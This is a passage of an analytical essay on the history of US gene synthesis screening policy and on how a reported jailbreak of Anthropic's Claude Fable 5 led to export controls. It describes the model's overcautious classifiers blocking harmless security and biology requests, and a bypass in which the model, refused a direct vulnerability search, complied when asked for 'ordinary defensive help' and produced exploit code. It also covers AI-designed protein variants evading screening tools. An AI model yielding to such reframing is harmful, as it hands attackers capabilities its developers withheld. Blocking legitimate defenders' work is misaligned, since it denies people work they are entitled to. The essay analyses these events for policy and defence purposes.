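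Mehta and Hopkins also present the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry group that still sets the main voluntary standard, as a response to the 2006 purchase and to the rebuilding of the 1918 influenza virus. Judging by the more detailed history, rivalry between companies and the approach of official guidance probably mattered at least as much as the 2006 newspaper article. In 2009 a group of German firms was finishing a code that required human review of suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper and fully automated check, which critics considered less thorough, and withdrew it by September. On 19 November the same two firms and three others founded the IGSC with a protocol that did require human review. The US government published its own draft standard eight days later.

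The steps that led to the government's guidance are documented. The advisory board reported in December 2006, and officials from several agencies formed a working group in response in June 2007. The group's work led to the Department of Health and Human Services' draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and the final version followed in October 2010. *The Guardian* may have added some urgency, but it isn't needed to explain the sequence.

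The advisory board had recommended mandatory common standards and a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. The working group preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could update easily and which needed no regulator. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the guidance as cheap and quick to adopt, and argued against anything stricter. Some people in the industry thought the guidance was less demanding than what they already did. A 2015 review found widespread compliance, but it too described a purchasing rule for federally funded researchers as a strong incentive for companies to comply.

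### Horsepox and the slow rewrite

News emerged in 2017 that the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, and they published the work in January 2018. Horsepox is not regulated, but it belongs to the same genus as smallpox. The result undermined specialists' assumption that such viruses were too large and awkward to build.

An established scientist had ordered DNA for a virus that was on no control list, so no check had failed. But a skilled laboratory could now do more with such DNA, which meant the same check had to prevent something worse.

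Epstein and colleagues write that government and industry began to consider stronger screening after the horsepox work. The White House science office opened a review in 2018, but its stated purpose was to catch up with changes in technology, markets and threats since 2010. The horsepox work probably helped prompt the review, though the evidence is again mostly timing. The review then lapsed until HHS restarted it with a request for comments in August 2020. HHS issued a draft in April 2022 and published the final version as *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).

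The 2023 guidance was still voluntary, but it was much broader than the 2010 version. The 2010 version covered double-stranded DNA and recommended that companies detect dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more. The 2023 version lowered this to 50 letters and added RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also covered harmful sequences from organisms that aren't on any control list, makers of benchtop machines, and laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Most people who responded in 2020 wanted a wider scope and a shorter minimum length, although some worried about the cost.

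### Influenza fragments and the first binding rule

Concern about AI, rather than a failed check, turned the advice into a requirement. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the White House science office to write a screening framework and research agencies to make compliance a condition of their grants. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which announced the result on 29 April, described screening as a way to limit AI-enabled misuse of biotechnology. The cause is documented in this case because the order itself called for the rule.

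In May 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply pieces of DNA from which a laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The White House had released the framework days before the finding became public, so its publication did not prompt the framework.

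The IGSC called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had carried out both the sequence and customer checks correctly. The objection is reasonable because a company that recognises a legitimate virology lab should usually fill its order. But it doesn't show how many of the 36 companies noticed what they were selling and decided to trust the buyer. Those companies would have stopped a stranger's order, while any that noticed nothing might have filled it.

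The government narrowed one part of the framework before finishing it that September. The April draft had covered every sequence found only in a regulated organism, which included too much harmless DNA. After comments from scientists and companies, the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Officials were willing to make this change even though researchers had publicly embarrassed the industry four months earlier.

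The framework was to take effect in two stages. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* lists the planned dates as 26 April 2025 for basic screening and 13 October 2026 for screening shorter sequences and checking for threats beyond the regulated lists. Companies would certify their own compliance. Two federal agencies were supposed to write technical standards and design tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

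On 5 May 2025 Trump signed a separate order on the safety of biological research. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework with something easier to enforce, and called for a plan, due by November 2025, to cover research without federal funding. Neither history of the policy connects this order to a particular failure of screening. Officials missed both deadlines, so for a year and a half an order meant to strengthen screening left the United States with fewer screening rules in force. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, said only that a new framework was coming. Some researchers did not know whether even the voluntary 2023 guidance still applied.

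### A failure that ended in a repair

During that gap, a Microsoft-led team published a paper on a screening weakness that it had already helped to fix. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, 2025) examined whether AI design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening programs would miss. The team used a computer to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening tools that DNA companies use.

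The team did not make any of the variants in a laboratory and instead used other software to estimate which ones were more likely to work like the original protein. Many may have been harmless, but the study cannot show how many.

Wittmann later said that the first variants "sailed right through", and Microsoft writes that thousands escaped detection. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, states more cautiously that not all of the tools could reliably detect the altered sequences. The weakness was serious, but its severity varied between tools.

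After software updates, the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the variants rated more likely to work, though individual tools may have done worse. The figure leaves out variants that the software rated less likely to work, and some of those ratings may be wrong. However, a missed sequence does not spread as an unlocked film does, because the order goes to a single customer, whom the company is supposed to check separately.

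The team borrowed its approach to disclosure from computer security, where a newly discovered flaw with no fix is called a "zero-day". According to *When AI Meets Biology*, by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, the project began in late 2023 and the partners worked in confidence for ten months on tests and repairs. They told DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers about the flaw, and went public only after companies had widely adopted the updates.

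Publication was harder. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Experts whom the team consulted had disagreed about how much to reveal, and as a compromise the team published the paper but restricted some of the data and code. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and give their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign agreements that may require secrecy. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the system running.

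Felten's team received a legal threat from the industry whose watermarks it had defeated. In this case, employees of the screening and DNA companies were co-authors. Their cooperation made a quick repair possible, but some of the people who measured how well the repair worked were employed by the firms that made it.

Wittmann hoped that offering a fix would prevent "a knee-jerk reaction" against useful AI tools, and so far it seems to have helped. Microsoft used the study in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) to argue for better screening, which it described as a targeted measure that would not restrict legitimate research. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in regulators focusing on DNA orders instead of AI models. Still, the study supports its argument, because the flaw was in the screening software, where the team could repair it.

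An update protects only the companies that install it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide. Some of the others may screen privately, but those that don't screen still detect nothing after the update.

### The push for a law in 2026

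The remaining problem was coverage, which more software could not fix. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the Washington think tank AEI, the bill would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers, with audits and realistic test orders. A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to develop technical standards.

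On 3 June, researchers, technology leaders, national security experts and former White House officials published the letter that Baker and Altman supported. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that the letter called for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening. Records would let investigators trace a suspicious order even if the screening software had missed it.

Unusually, much of the industry wants to be regulated. Large companies such as Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed screening bills. They already pay for checks, so a law would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can also entrench big firms, which can comply more easily than small ones. They suggest clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small companies don't have to build their own systems.

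### What the November policy requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It applies to organisations that receive federal money for life-sciences research, directly or through another grantee. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers on a public list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

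To join the list, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, a company could declare its own compliance, but now NIST will set the standards and test both the software and the suppliers.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes two other changes. First, benchtop machines sold under the policy may not run a job until a verified screening system has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Second, a researcher or institution that violates the policy can now lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one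 researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. Much of that schedule depends on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". The government has not provided enough money for the work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. If NIST falls behind, laboratories could be required to buy from approved suppliers before many are available, or the government could postpone the deadline again.

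The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. By one estimate, about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but nothing enforces this. Many will probably do so anyway because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks. NTI wants Congress to combine the Cotton–Klobuchar bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to undo than an executive policy, as the fate of the 2024 framework suggests.

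### Rules elsewhere

Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary, like the similar American guidance of 2023. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to conduct screening, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. In October 2026, Mehta and Hopkins expected it to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's government has proposed mandatory screening as part of a wider bill on gene technology, but the bill has stalled over disagreements about genetically modified organisms.

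China and India have no national screening policy, though the large Chinese supplier BGI belongs to the IGSC. American rules may still have some effect there, because US customers buy roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and a foreign company would have to comply to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy covers only part of that market, so it will have less effect abroad.

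### Too weak, or only one tool?

Most experts *Science* interviewed welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who had advised *The Guardian*'s reporter in 2006, considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would have the time and money. Esvelt, who co-wrote the influenza study, said the policy would make misuse harder, but he thought some of its key terms were vague and objected that it covered only federally funded researchers. He hopes it will push companies to screen everyone, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous sequences. Esvelt also founded a group that offers free screening software, so he has a stake in wider adoption, though not an obvious financial one.

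Gronvall shares some of these complaints. She notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does little about benchtop machines already in laboratories, because it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Her larger worry is that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so better checks on orders leave other routes open. She considers screening necessary but, as 王 reports, only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparation and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

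Gronvall has also supported a mandate. In 2021 she testified in favour of a Maryland bill that would have required suppliers to obtain certification. Her ideas for depending less on the check are compatible with Esvelt's for strengthening it, unless giving money or political attention to one leaves less for the other. Vaccines also have the advantage of working however an attacker obtained the pathogen.

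Epstein and colleagues describe a more sceptical school of thought, which considers screening requirements largely performative because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That oversight adds a layer of protection when the scientist is supervised, but it offers much less protection against someone who sets up a false company, as the newspaper did in 2006.

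### Twenty years for one recommendation

The clearest fault in this history is delay. In December 2006, the advisory board proposed tying federal research money to compliant suppliers. If the present timetable holds, the requirement will take full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years later. Political attention increased quickly in recent years, but binding obligations barely increased. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 onwards, but their list includes letters from members of Congress and bills that never passed.

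Some of the delay had good reasons. In 2010 officials had no reliable way to define dangerous sequences beyond the regulated lists, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that a mandate without good tests can become a paperwork exercise. NIST has only recently developed such tests. But technical difficulty can't explain why a review lapsed in 2018, or why the government withdrew one framework before writing another.

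The rules look mostly proportionate. Verification addresses a plain weakness in self-certification, and controls on new benchtop machines extend oversight to DNA made outside the factory. The cost per order should be small if IFP's figures for customer vetting hold up. The penalties are more worrying, because an institution could suffer badly for one person's purchasing mistake, and Esvelt expects a heavy workload for biosafety staff. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, offer a useful standard. By 2030 they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and 90 per cent to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. If detection improves but ordinary researchers wait weeks for routine orders, the policy is starting to overreach.

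The smallpox law of 2004 comes closest to overreach so far, and it responded to fear of a future attack rather than to a bypass. Every demonstration since then has come from a journalist or a scientist rather than an attacker, which may be why officials felt able to take their time. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes free screening software, predicts that a deliberately caused pandemic would almost certainly lead to "draconian research restrictions". Nobody can test that prediction safely, but it gives even scientists who dislike paperwork a reason to want modest rules in place beforehand.

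## How a reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 off the market

On a Thursday in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. By about ten on Friday night, users had lost access to the model. The US government had forced it off the market in about a day, after taking almost twenty years to tie research money to DNA screening. The government had other reasons for alarm, but the way Anthropic released the model had also made its safeguards unusually important.

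### One model, two levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published at launch. Mythos 5 was available to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies that run critical software look for flaws before attackers do. Anyone could use Fable 5, so a member of the public who got past all its safeguards would have a hacking tool that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

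Fable 5 has several layers of protection. The model is trained to decline dangerous requests, which is called *refusal*. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* also check requests and answers, and block those they flag as dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and work on building frontier AI models.

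When a classifier is triggered, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. An honest user who sets off a false alarm therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. An attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway.

Access rules determine who may use the version with fewer safeguards. Monitoring stored conversations can reveal an attack split into many innocent-looking requests, but only after the model has answered some of them.

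The classifiers were probably Fable 5's most important safeguard. The access rules kept nobody from using the model, and monitoring came too late to stop a first attempt. Anthropic also credits the classifiers, rather than refusal, with limiting Fable 5's performance on hacking tests to roughly that of Opus 4.8.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Cybersecurity requests are hard for classifiers to sort because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Both need to find a program's flaws, whether to exploit them or repair them.

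Anthropic sorts these requests into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as help with ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), until it can better confirm who is asking. It is less strict about low-risk work, including finding flaws that other models can already find. It does not intend to block ordinary debugging.

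No classifier can follow these boundaries exactly, so Anthropic adds a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Someone who gets a request in this band past the classifier has bypassed the safeguard but probably hasn't obtained anything harmful. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

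The safeguards get in the way of honest users. Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk security requests and that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad.

The margin also makes bypasses harder to interpret. To an outside observer, a user who gets a blocked answer has defeated the safeguard, whether or not the answer was dangerous. Anthropic and the government soon disagreed about whether Amazon's researchers had only got past the margin or had reached dangerous material.

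### What the tests had found by 9 June

A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets past an AI model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour, but a *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so it worries developers much more.

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, offering outsiders rewards for reporting flaws in the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. In a further test, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them.

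The least reassuring result was that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That deserves more weight than the number of hours spent on the bug bounty, because a few specialists can find what many less experienced testers miss. AISI had also broken safeguards before. Computer Weekly reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, which is an improvement but still a short time.

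Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and hoped to make the search slow and expensive enough that it could catch them first through monitoring. Most of what the public knows about these tests, including those run by outsiders, comes from Anthropic.

The company had therefore predicted a narrow bypass, and finding one did not by itself refute its case for release. Some officials thought the same prediction counted against releasing the model. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had distributed the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026).

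### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company, who said Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and heard no objection. Anthropic itself said it had explicit approval.

That week, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and got past its safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company what its researchers had found.

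The government learned of the bypass on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for *Fortune* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Two sources familiar with Amazon said Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

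Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that cited a national security threat, without further details, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's executives answered that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things.

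At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But under the US "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone.

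Reddie (2026) allows in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have suited Anthropic politically. But the shutdown doesn't seem to have surprised the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising what the letter would mean in practice. Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

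### Negotiating the return

On Saturday 13 June David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday. On Monday dozens of security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By Tuesday the talks had stalled with the controls still in place.

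According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials in the talks insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass. Many security specialists think such safeguards are impossible with current methods, and Anthropic had said much the same at launch. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, warns that requiring perfect control might rule out useful frontier models altogether.

On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a more achievable plan to restore access and agree on how to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous. The technical work continued in the meantime. According to the US official, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, found its first changes inadequate.

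Mythos 5 came back first. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use it without a licence. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could name everyone who would be using it.

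The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that, in more than 99 per cent of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon described. It says the model may give some information in the remaining cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

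The new classifier that Anthropic used to close the bypass also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which interrupts programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was. For Fable 5.1, a later and more capable version, Anthropic says it kept a wide safety margin but reduced false alarms below their level at Fable 5's original launch.

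### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass had almost no *capability gain*, meaning it gave an attacker very little beyond the tools they already had. When the company ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not gone beyond it.

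Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties, gave the most detailed outside assessment. Anthropic had privately shared the paper with her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used software with publicly known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but complied when they asked for ordinary defensive help. The researchers then did several steps by hand. She thought this "should never have triggered an export control".

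Her account supports Anthropic on an important point, because flaws that are already public or planted by researchers give an attacker nothing new to exploit. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for some caution. But she told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order. By her account, the other experts who signed the open letter had not read the paper, so their views count for less on this question than on whether the policy made sense.

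Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, so her first prediction was too pessimistic, but the extra false alarms bear out the second. In a later post, after the model returned, she still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

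Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could do what the researchers asked of Fable 5, but the same technique might have worked on harder tasks where those models would have failed. Ruling that out would require testing the technique on such tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparisons it describes cover only the examples in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. On that view, a bypass of Fable 5 matters more than the same bypass of a weaker model because it might expose abilities the weaker model lacks.

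The exploit code is also harder to classify than either side suggested. Anthropic did not mention it in its first statement and later described the episode as routine defensive work, yet writing exploits is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Moussouris describes the researchers' scripts as tests of whether a repair had worked. The scripts can be both exploits and tests, because the usual way to test a repair is to try the original attack again.

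### Complaints about Anthropic's conduct

Officials were at least as angry about how Anthropic had handled the report. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused the government's request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks thought this was inconsistent for a company that presented itself as putting safety first and, he said, had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

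How a company reacts to a warning matters for safety. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 relied on its ability to notice jailbreaks and respond quickly, so a dismissive first reaction could reasonably have made officials less confident in that part of the case. But the reaction could not make the technique more dangerous. If Anthropic had only 90 minutes to respond, without details of the threat, it had little chance to show how it would handle a specific jailbreak.

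The government published little that would help outsiders decide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted days after the order that officials had released neither the order nor the reasons for it. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that, at the time, the government had given it only verbal evidence. The US official said the government had run its own tests, but the results are not public. The report of CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards comes from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could hold that opinion and still have rejected the first fixes, since strong safeguards can have a gap, but only CAISI could confirm this.

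On the public evidence, the order looks like overreach if it was meant to address Amazon's findings. It took Fable 5 away from all its users while weaker models that could do the same things stayed on the market. Temporarily switching all programming requests to Opus 4.8 would also have been disruptive, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. The order could look more justified if the government's unpublished tests found that the technique worked on more dangerous tasks.

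### Other reasons for the order

The bypass does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had a version with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so they did not need a jailbreak. Either some other concern contributed, or officials wrote the order more broadly than its stated purpose required.

One possible reason for the shutdown is concern about China. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that unauthorised Chinese access was among the administration's concerns. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos and feared that the group might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

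The two sides had already argued about who should get Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The Washington Post* reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House said it first threatened export controls over this kind of access, a couple of weeks before the Amazon report. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked, without being threatened with export controls. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

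This history helps explain the speed of the order, since some officials already wanted to use this response by Friday 12 June. It also fits what Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

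Others suspected the order was motivated by a grudge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration had responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American business. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were behind the order, given what he called the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic. Sacks and a White House official denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

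The public record can't settle this. The earlier fight may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but the NSA's worries about who had Mythos explain the order's scope more directly. Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings. According to *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought the order on the company. On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay that called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and used Mythos as his main example of the danger.

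### A new use for export controls

The Commerce Department regularly sends companies "is-informed" letters, which are private notices that a particular export needs a licence. It has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was also an is-informed letter, but it covered every foreign national rather than a few suspicious customers.

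Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using such a power to restrict people from every country, whatever they planned to do with the model.

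The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's or its partners' computers, and a customer in Toronto only sends text and gets text back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the department's website, and companies still relied on them. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and it would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

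Mayer Brown thinks this may have been the first time the department treated a model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules had dealt with model weights or source code.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Critics also objected on free speech grounds, since courts have treated published code as protected expression. That argument may be weaker than it sounds, since it did not protect DeCSS. The broadcast flag, which failed because the FCC had exceeded its authority, is a more promising precedent for Anthropic.

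Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's authority. Because the government has lifted the controls, a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on, as happened when Felten's team sued the music industry.

The order also had little internal review. Kessler told Congress that no other department had to approve it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the government can send an is-informed letter without their formal agreement. This makes the letters useful in an emergency, but it also meant that no formal process required anyone outside the Commerce Department to consider whether a worldwide ban was proportionate to the problem.

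Moussouris had seen a broad export rule cause trouble before. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on military and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording also covered researchers who report flaws and teams that respond to attacks, and she served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them. The Fable 5 restriction on defenders lasted less than three weeks, but during that time allied governments and companies could not use a tool that some of them relied on to find flaws in critical systems.

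### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic published four commitments on 30 June. It will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with technical staff to help with testing. It will quickly investigate major jailbreaks, tell the relevant agencies about them and share the new safeguards for independent tests. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing, though it did not say how much. It will also work towards a shared voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

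Early access to safeguards is probably the most useful of these, because the dispute was about how well Fable 5's protections worked rather than what the model could do without them. It isn't entirely new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and says US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The promise to report jailbreaks quickly responds more directly to the complaint about Anthropic's conduct. If Anthropic had given the Treasury its assessment of the Amazon report, officials would at least have had an explanation of the safety margin before they heard that someone had breached it.

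The company also opened a new reward programme for people who report jailbreaks, planned round-the-clock monitoring of the most important reporting channels, and began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

It is unclear how many of these promises were conditions of the deal. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Anthropic describes the common standard as voluntary, but it also wants Congress to write binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. The government made no matching public promise to give a company more notice next time or to show it the evidence.

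## From one withdrawn model to government review before release

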